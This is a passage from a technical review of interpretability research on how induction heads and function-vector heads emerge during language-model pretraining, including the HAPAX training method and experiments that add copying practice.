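In fully trained models, few-shot accuracy depends more on FV heads than on induction heads, but induction heads form first. Yin and Steinhardt scored the attention heads at eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models and found this order in all seven.

Pythia models train for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and FV heads around step 16,000, after about 34 billion. The average score of the top induction heads rose sharply and then levelled off or fell slightly. The average score of the top FV heads rose slowly until the end of training.

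Eight checkpoints give only rough dates for when the heads form. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports that even the full set of public Pythia checkpoints is too sparse around steps 1,000 to 10,000 to show induction heads forming in detail. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) gives a narrower date for Pythia 1B. At step 512, the head that would end up as the strongest induction head gave the correct token only about 4 times as much attention as other tokens. By step 1,000, the model's strongest induction head gave the correct token 125 times as much attention as other tokens.

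The order in which the two kinds of head emerge is more certain than the timing. Kapl and colleagues also found that FV heads emerged later than induction heads in their 3B models, but their checkpoints were too far apart to show when the first induction heads formed.

### What makes induction heads form

The first half of this sequence is much better understood than the second. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models on a billion tokens of web text, varying the number of sequences in each update (the batch size, B) and the length of each sequence (the context length, C). They found that

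updates until induction heads start to form ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62).

Pythia uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update, so the formula puts the start of the rise at about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. This is compatible with strong induction heads at step 1,000. The fit included Pythia models, so this example illustrates the formula but does not test it. Across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, and model size made no significant difference.

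When each training update uses more tokens, induction heads form after fewer updates but more total tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates needed by about 23% but raises the number of tokens by about 55%. Doubling the context length reduces updates by about 35% and raises tokens by about 30%.

Induction heads also form only when copying helps predict the training text. They never formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, probably because such short sequences contain few repeated pairs of tokens. When Aoyama and colleagues increased the share of sequences with a repeated pair, the heads became stronger but did not form significantly earlier. The correlation between that share and the time of formation was −0.64, so there may have been too few runs to detect a real effect.

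In a further experiment, they controlled two properties of the text:

- Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence.
- Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before.

They trained 60 small models with different combinations of the two. The boundary between models that formed induction heads and models that did not was roughly

reliability needed = 0.156 · frequency^−0.378.

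If half the tokens are repeats, the same token has to follow about 20% of the time for induction heads to form. If only 1% are repeats, it has to follow about 89% of the time. Reliability (how often the same token follows) matters more than frequency (the share of tokens that are repeats). Repeated pairs make up 3% of tokens both when frequency is 10% and reliability is 30%, and when the two values are swapped. Induction heads formed only at the higher reliability, where copying is right three times as often.

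### Why a longer context can speed up or slow down induction heads

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* derives the training process mathematically for a simplified two-layer model. The model sees N items, each followed by a label, and then has to give the label of one of those items. Under the paper's assumptions, training moves the weights in only 19 independent directions, however many weights the model has. Three of these directions make up the induction head, and they develop in a fixed order:

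1. The output layer learns to pass on what attention retrieves. Untrained attention returns an average of the whole context, which contains a little of the correct label. This step takes time proportional to N.
2. The second attention layer learns to find the label whose item matches the query. At this point the first layer supplies only a faint trace of each label's item, so the training signal is weak and the step takes time proportional to N².
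3. The first attention layer learns to attend from each label to the item before it. The other two parts are now in place, so the signal is strong and this step is quick.

The previous-token step runs first in the finished circuit but develops last. The slow second step followed by a quick third one also helps explain why induction seems to appear suddenly. When the researchers trained only these three directions and fixed the other 16 at zero, the induction head formed slightly sooner.

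For large N, doubling the number of pairs makes the induction head take about four times as long to form. This can be reconciled with the result that longer contexts reduce the number of updates, because the proof assumes that each update averages over all possible data. Under that assumption, a longer context adds wrong labels without adding any training data. In ordinary text, it also means more tokens per update and more repeated pairs. Aoyama and colleagues explain in much the same way why a separate study of a recall task found that longer contexts delayed induction heads.

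The sudden appearance of induction heads does not seem to require a special batch of text. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training samples contributed most to these heads and found that the samples were spread evenly over training. Masking 95% of the samples in a 100-step window during the jump did not stop the heads from developing.

These results concern induction heads only. Aoyama and colleagues trained their own models on a billion tokens, whereas FV heads appear in Pythia after about 34 billion.

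### Heads that change from one kind to the other

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked individual heads and found that many of the final FV heads began as induction heads. Early in training, these heads have low FV scores and induction scores about as high as those of dedicated induction heads. As training continues, their induction scores fall and their FV scores rise.

They found no head that changed from an FV head into an induction head. The heads that were induction heads at the end of training had low FV scores throughout. This is limited evidence that such a change can't happen, because FV scores stay low until about step 16,000 and then keep rising, so a head would have had little opportunity to become a strong FV head before becoming an induction head.

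The paper says in some places that "many" FV heads began as induction heads and in others that "some" did, but it gives no count. It also doesn't compare how often early induction heads and other heads become FV heads, so it is hard to say how much an early induction role improves a head's chances.

These score trajectories also don't come from an intervention, so they show that the same head had one property and later another, but not that the first helped produce the second. Kapl and colleagues don't settle this either, because they tracked the final induction heads by induction score and the final FV heads by FV score. Their results reproduce the order in which the two kinds of head appear, but not the change within a head.

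A falling induction score can also have other causes. Xu tracked induction heads in Pythia 1B and two models of similar size, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, and compared the heads that first passed the threshold for induction with those that passed it at the end. Only about a third of the combined heads were in both sets. Each set contained just a few heads, so these proportions are rough.

In Pythia 1B, three early induction heads came to attend mainly to the first token of the text, which is common for heads that contribute little. Removing them lowered accuracy on an induction test by 10.2 percentage points early in training but had almost no effect at the end. One head in OLMoE lost its induction score because it began to attend to the earlier copy of the current token instead of the token after that copy. It still contributed to induction, since removing it from the finished model lowered accuracy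 by 3.1 points, a large loss for a model that scored only about 4–5% on the test.

Xu did not measure FV scores, so some of these heads may also have become FV heads. This could be true even of the three in Pythia 1B, because a head that attends to the first token in random text, where there is no task, might still pass on task information in a few-shot prompt.

Concept induction heads, which copy whole words by meaning, may develop in a similar way. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* reports that some of the top concept heads in OLMo-2-7B had high token copying scores earlier in training. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9B. The published trajectories cover only the top four heads of each kind in each model, so they show that the change can happen but not how common it is.

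### Two conjectures

Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations for the link between the two kinds of head. The first is that induction heads are an early version of FV heads. In this account, a model learns the simpler induction mechanism first, and some heads later switch to the FV mechanism, which works better on few-shot tasks.

The order in which the heads appear and the heads that change from one kind to the other fit well with the idea that FV heads take over the role of induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt also cite the small effect of removing induction heads from fully trained models, which this idea would explain. But many strong induction heads remain at the end of training, and models still use them to predict ordinary text, so FV heads replace them at most for few-shot tasks.

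Some FV heads had low induction scores at every checkpoint, which is the main difficulty for the conjecture. Unless these heads had a brief induction phase between two checkpoints, this finding rules out the strictest version, in which every FV head must first be an induction head. A weaker version remains possible, in which a model needs some induction heads before it can develop any FV heads. Şahin and colleagues tested this kind of dependence by training models with less incentive to copy.

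The second conjecture is that FV heads combine induction with some other mechanism. On this view, a head that seems to change from an induction head into an FV head still performs induction, but its induction score falls because its attention serves several purposes. This would explain why induction and FV scores are correlated. The function induction heads that Ye and colleagues found in Gemma-2-9B may be an example, since they attend like induction heads but write a vector that makes the model perform an operation.

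Yin and Steinhardt think their ablations count against this conjecture. Few-shot accuracy fell sharply even when they removed only the FV heads without high induction scores. Those heads should matter less if FV heads depend on induction.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because the ablations spared only the heads with the highest induction scores. Most FV heads rank a little below those, so many of the removed heads may still have performed some induction. The FV heads that never had a high induction score are a more serious problem for the second conjecture, as for the first, because a head that never performs induction cannot combine it with anything.

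The evidence suggests that FV heads form in more than one way. Some seem to develop from induction heads, perhaps keeping part of the old mechanism, and others do not. A looser kind of matching, which tests on random text would miss, might also be useful in few-shot prompts. A head could stop matching exact repeats but still find the labels in the examples, and its induction score would then exaggerate how much it had changed.

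### Why accuracy rises before FV heads appear

The training curves are a problem for the claim that FV heads drive few-shot learning. In all seven Pythia models, few-shot accuracy began to improve around the time induction heads appeared, well before FV heads were visible, and kept improving gradually through the rest of training.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may produce the first gains and FV heads the later ones. This is plausible because a model that has just learned to copy can repeat one of the labels in a two-label prompt and be right about half the time, though copying would help much less with translation.

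If this explanation is right, the early gains should come mostly from tasks whose answers appear in the prompt. The published training curves average accuracy over all test tasks, so they cannot show whether this is true.

Another possibility is that FV heads are already contributing but their scores are too low to notice. FV scores are small even in fully trained models. If ten heads each raised the probability of the right answer by one percentage point, together they could noticeably improve accuracy, but each head's score of 0.01 would look like zero on most plots.

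The FV score also depends on what the rest of the model has learned. At step 1,000, a head's output may already encode the task "name the capital", but if the model has not yet learned that Cairo is the capital of Egypt, inserting that output cannot make "Cairo" much more likely. FV scores may therefore rise partly because the model is learning facts and vocabulary, and the heads may carry task information before their scores rise. The induction score does not depend on knowledge of the world.

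The early rise in accuracy might also have little to do with either kind of head. Models learn many things in their first few thousand steps, such as which words are common and which tend to occur together, and any of these could improve few-shot answers. The same doubt applies to the early jump in the token-loss difference.

The two measures of in-context learning soon diverge. In the models that Kapl and colleagues trained, few-shot performance improved during training while the token-loss difference declined, because predictions improved more for early tokens than for late ones. The measures' initial agreement is therefore weak evidence that induction heads explain the later gains in few-shot accuracy.

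Ablating both kinds of head at checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 16,000 would help separate these explanations. If induction heads produce the early gains, ablating them at step 5,000 should hurt few-shot accuracy more than it does in the finished model. Ablating the heads that later become FV heads at the same step would show whether they already contribute despite their low scores. Yin and Steinhardt report ablations only for finished models.

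## Training models with the incentive to copy removed

To test whether FV heads need induction heads, researchers have to change how models are trained. In *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained models without an incentive to copy and checked whether they still learned abstractive tasks. The revised version of the paper is titled *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*.

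### Ignoring the tokens that copying can predict

A language model learns by adjusting its weights to lower its average loss across tokens. The new method, HAPAX, leaves a token out of that average if the token and the one before it have already occurred as a pair in the same stretch of text. The name comes from *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text.

Take "the red fox saw the red fox run", with one token per word. The first four words contain no repeated pair, so they all count. The rule treats the rest as follows:

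- The second "the" counts, because "saw the" is a new pair.
- The second "red" is left out, because "the red" has occurred before.
- The second "fox" is left out, because "red fox" has occurred before.
- "Run" counts, because "fox run" is new.

The model still reads the ignored words and can use them to predict later ones. The quantity it learns to lower is

loss = −(1/N) · Σ log P(token | all earlier tokens), summed over the N tokens that count.

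This rule discourages copying as well as removing the reward for it, which helps explain several of the results. After the second "fox", an induction head would predict "saw". If the next word had been "saw", the pair "fox saw" would have been a repeat and the rule would have excluded it. So at every token that counts, copying what followed the earlier occurrence gives the wrong answer.

The team trained an ordinary model and a HAPAX model, each with a billion parameters and 128 attention heads, using the design and settings of Pythia 1B. It trained both on the same 41.7 billion tokens over 19,900 steps, but left out the loss on 31.7% of those tokens for the HAPAX model.

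Şahin and colleagues first tried to suppress the heads directly. They penalised the induction attention pattern on ordinary text, which lowered induction scores, but the model still repeated random sequences by reading the information from a neighbouring position. A low induction score therefore does not prove that a model cannot copy. In a smaller model, they reset the weights of any head whose induction score rose above 0.3, and the model formed three times as many induction heads as usual. The models kept developing ways to copy as long as copying lowered the loss.

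### How much copying remained

By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached an induction score above 80%, with scores rising suddenly early in training and then declining. In the HAPAX model, only one head did, and induction scores rose gradually.

Many of the HAPAX model's remaining matching heads no longer copied. Six of the ten heads with the highest induction scores lowered the probability of the correct token, compared with two of ten in the ordinary model.

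The HAPAX model also did worse than the ordinary model on extractive tasks. Şahin and colleagues tested 28 of them and found a statistically significant difference on 24, with the HAPAX model worse on 23 of those. When the task was to pick the first item from a list of three, it was right 19.1% of the time, against 94.9% for the ordinary model. Choosing an item from the list at random would have scored about 33%, so the HAPAX model seems to have avoided repeating words from the prompt.

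Some induction remained, and one head still had a score close to 100%. This may be because previous-token heads, the first half of the induction circuit, are also useful for other things, such as joining the pieces of a word. To test whether these heads are enough to produce some matching, the team took the output of a layer with strong previous-token heads from the ordinary model at step 5,000 and inserted it into an untrained copy. The highest induction score in the untrained model rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three heads that then scored highest were also among the top five in the fully trained model. The effect is small, but it suggests that some heads start with a slight tendency to match, which previous-token information brings out.

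### Tasks whose answer is not in the prompt

The main test used 34 abstractive tasks with five examples per prompt. Şahin and colleagues ran it once with ordinary prompts and once with prompts in which no example had the same answer as the query. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Tasks | Ordinary model | HAPAX model | Ordinary model, answer excluded | HAPAX model, answer excluded |
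|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Whole sentences (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

With ordinary prompts, the HAPAX model scored almost as well as the ordinary model, although nearly a third of the tokens contributed nothing to its training. When the prompts excluded the answer, it scored 7 points higher than the ordinary model.

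The ordinary model scores higher than the HAPAX model on the three sentence tasks, which are identifying the topic of a news story, identifying the sentiment of a film review and answering a multiple-choice question. All three have few possible answers, so the ordinary model could get much of its score by copying one from the examples. Without these tasks, the averages on ordinary prompts would be 18.8% for the ordinary model and 20.4% for the HAPAX model.

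The HAPAX model's accuracy on sentence tasks rose when the answer was missing from the examples, going from 17.4% to 36.8% on film reviews. If the answer is "positive" and no example may share it, all five examples are labelled "negative", and a model trained not to repeat itself will tend towards "positive". The gain therefore shouldn't be read as a better understanding of reviews. Excluding the answer favours the HAPAX model on tasks with few labels, while ordinary prompts put it at a disadvantage.

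Tasks whose answers rarely repeat give a fairer comparison, because excluding the answer changes little. On ordinary prompts, the HAPAX model put 78.2% of verbs into the past tense correctly, against 55.3% for the ordinary model. It also did better on plurals (76.6% against 63.9%) and capitals (42.3% against 29.6%). Its average translation score was higher too, but both models translated so poorly that the difference is weak evidence. Overall, these results are good evidence that a model can learn some abstractive tasks with much less copying ability.

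A larger pair of models, each with 2.8 billion parameters and trained on 52.4 billion tokens, gave a similar result. The HAPAX version did worse on all 28 extractive tasks but averaged 25.2% on the abstractive ones, compared with 23.0% for the ordinary version. It still did worse on sentence tasks with ordinary prompts, by 23.2% to 41.2%.

A stricter version of HAPAX also ignored pairs of near-matches, such as "National" with and without a space before it, which exact matching treats as different tokens although the model represents them similarly. This raised the ignored share to 52.5%. Average accuracy on the abstractive tasks fell to 10.9%, or 12.8% with the answer excluded, both below the ordinary model's accuracy. The 1B model still named 29.1% of capitals correctly and translated better than either of the other two.

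Şahin and colleagues point out that the stricter rule also removes a lot of useful training signal. That may explain the drop, but looser forms of copying may also matter for abstractive tasks. Training a model with a random 52.5% of tokens ignored would help distinguish these explanations.

### FV heads form anyway

According to the appendix, the HAPAX model developed both FV heads and concept induction heads, which copy whole words by meaning. Removing FV heads also hurt performance on abstractive tasks more than removing heads with high induction scores did. This repeats the 2025 ablation result in a model that already had few strong induction heads.

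The HAPAX run ended at step 19,900, near the start of the period in which FV heads normally develop. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt first saw FV heads at around step 16,000 and found their scores still rising at step 143,000. The HAPAX run shows that FV heads can start to form without the usual surge of induction heads, but they might have ended up weaker or fewer than usual after a full run.

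Abstractive learning may depend more on previous-token heads than on induction heads. In the ordinary model, ablating the two strongest previous-token heads brought accuracy close to zero. In the HAPAX models, accuracy fell more gradually as more of these heads were ablated. To use a few-shot prompt, a model has to tell which answer belongs to which input, and previous-token heads could help with that whether or not the model copies anything. HAPAX left the other reasons for developing these heads, so the experiment doesn't test whether abstractive learning could work without them.

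### What the token-loss difference measures

HAPAX also separates two things that the token-loss difference normally combines. At any position, the average loss is

loss = (share of copyable tokens · their loss) + (share of other tokens · their loss).

The share of copyable tokens grows as a text goes on, because more token pairs have already occurred. In an invented example, 15% of tokens at position 50 and 40% at position 500 complete an earlier pair. Suppose two models predict the other tokens equally well, with a loss of 3.5 at position 50 and 3.4 at position 500. On copyable tokens, the model that copies well has a loss of 1.0, while the model that avoids copying has a loss of 4.0.

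| | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that copies | 3.13 | 2.44 | 0.69 |
| Model that avoids copying | 3.58 | 3.64 | −0.07 |

The two models use context equally well for everything except copying, and both improve by 0.1 on tokens that copying cannot predict. But on the standard measure, one appears to be a capable in-context learner while the other appears to get worse with context.

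The real models behaved much like this. In two repeat runs, the ordinary model's token-loss difference jumped to about 0.45 by step 1,600, then settled at about 0.42. The HAPAX model's difference stayed near zero until about step 1,800, then became steadily more negative, even as its accuracy on abstractive tasks rose.

When Şahin and colleagues used only texts in which copying could predict neither token 50 nor token 500, the ordinary model's jump disappeared and the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. Since the standard measure mostly tracks copying, ablating induction heads can strongly affect it even in models whose few-shot accuracy hardly changes.

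HAPAX separates copyable tokens from other tokens only roughly. In a long English text, "of the" soon repeats, and HAPAX treats the "the" in each repeat as copyable, although a model can predict it from general knowledge of English. The share of tokens that a model needs induction heads to predict is therefore probably below 31.7%. The improvement on the remaining tokens doesn't measure few-shot learning, since it could come from recognising the topic or style of a text.

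### Whether induction heads are a stepping stone

Yin and Steinhardt's first conjecture is that induction heads are an early version of FV heads. The HAPAX results count against the version of this conjecture in which a model needs the sudden rise of induction heads before it can learn abstractive tasks. In the two repeat runs, the ordinary and HAPAX models both stayed below 3% on abstractive tasks with the answer excluded until step 3,000, and then improved together. If the sudden rise were necessary, the HAPAX model, which lacks it, should have improved later or not at all.

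A weaker version of the hypothesis is still possible, in which a few induction heads are enough. The HAPAX model kept one very strong matching head and some ability to repeat random tokens, and nobody knows how many such heads a model would need as a starting point. Ruling out the weaker version would require a model with no induction heads at all.

The study also did not track whether individual heads changed from one kind to the other. In the ordinary model, many heads' induction scores rose early and then fell, as they would if the heads were converting. The HAPAX model had fewer heads with this pattern and still developed FV heads. Conversion could still be the usual route in ordinary training, however, because a model may build FV heads another way only when it has few induction heads to convert.

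The main comparison uses one training run of each kind. The two repeat runs used different random starting weights, hardware and number formats, and showed the same contrast. Eight and nine heads had induction scores above 80% in the ordinary models, compared with one and two in the HAPAX models. The finding that the surge can be suppressed is therefore fairly secure, but the exact accuracy figures are less certain, and small differences between the two models on single tasks could be due to chance.

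### Adding practice at copying

Sabry and Belz instead changed the training data to give models more practice at copying. If stronger induction heads help a model learn from examples, this practice should improve few-shot accuracy.

The researchers mixed short artificial sequences into ordinary text. In the first version, each sequence consisted of 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. A second version repeated the tokens in reverse order, and a third used one of the two orders at random. The chance of inserting a sequence before each natural text started at 50% and fell steadily to zero by the end of training. All models of a given size used the same amount of compute, so the artificial sequences replaced some natural text.

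The next table shows average accuracy in per cent on 19 of Todd and colleagues' tasks, with ten examples per prompt and three training runs per condition.

| Parameters | Natural text only | Forward copies added | Reversed copies added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 5.3 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| 500 million | 9.6 | 7.8 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| 1 billion | 20.0 | 15.2 | 14.7 | 14.9 |

Training with extra copying did not help consistently at any model size, and it clearly hurt the 1B model, even though ten of the 19 tasks are extractive and should have benefited from practice at copying. The 1B model trained with forward copies picked the first of three items correctly 52.4% of the time, compared with 69.4% for the model trained on natural text. On a separate set of 14 standard benchmarks, all four kinds of training gave similar averages, but many of the scores were close to chance.

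At a billion parameters, the model trained on natural text had both stronger induction heads and better accuracy than the model trained with added copies. Since the added copies didn't strengthen induction heads at this size, the difference in accuracy, the largest in the table, is not evidence that stronger induction heads are no use for few-shot learning. The smaller models are more informative because the added copies brought induction activity into earlier layers and spread it over slightly more heads, with little or no benefit to accuracy.

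Training on less natural text may also have hurt the models. Sabry and Belz measured perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, where lower is better) on natural text the models had not seen. At a billion parameters, perplexity was 14.1 after training on natural text alone and 14.9 with any of the artificial sequences, and the gap was wider in the smaller models. A model that is worse at English will probably be worse at many few-shot tasks, regardless of what its induction heads do.

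HAPAX greatly reduced copying and left much of the abstractive ability intact, whereas Sabry and Belz's added sequences changed induction heads only modestly and displaced natural text from training. Nine of Sabry and Belz's tasks are abstractive, but they concern spelling, word length and ordered lists such as the days of the week, and none involves translating a word or naming a capital city. Their results are better evidence about whether copying practice is a good use of training time than about whether FV heads need induction heads.

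Reducing copying does not by itself produce other skills either. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models made-up words whose endings depend on size and number. A prompt might define "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many, show that one big "zud" is "zud-or-um", and ask for many big "wugs". The right answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the ending of the closest example will answer "wug-or-um". While further training a 360-million-parameter model, the team penalised ten heads that favoured the copied answer until those heads almost stopped attending to the copied ending. The model still never produced the right form. In a separate experiment, models did learn to produce it when trained on artificial documents that defined endings and then asked for them.

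These models had already learned to copy before the team intervened, so the experiment cannot show how they would have developed if they had never learned to copy. *Patterning* (2026) describes a method that might show this. Giving more or less weight to training text with repeated patterns made the induction circuit in a small language model form earlier or later, and suppressing those patterns altogether prevented it from forming. Using the same method on a model large enough to name capitals from examples could show whether FV heads develop without induction heads to build on.
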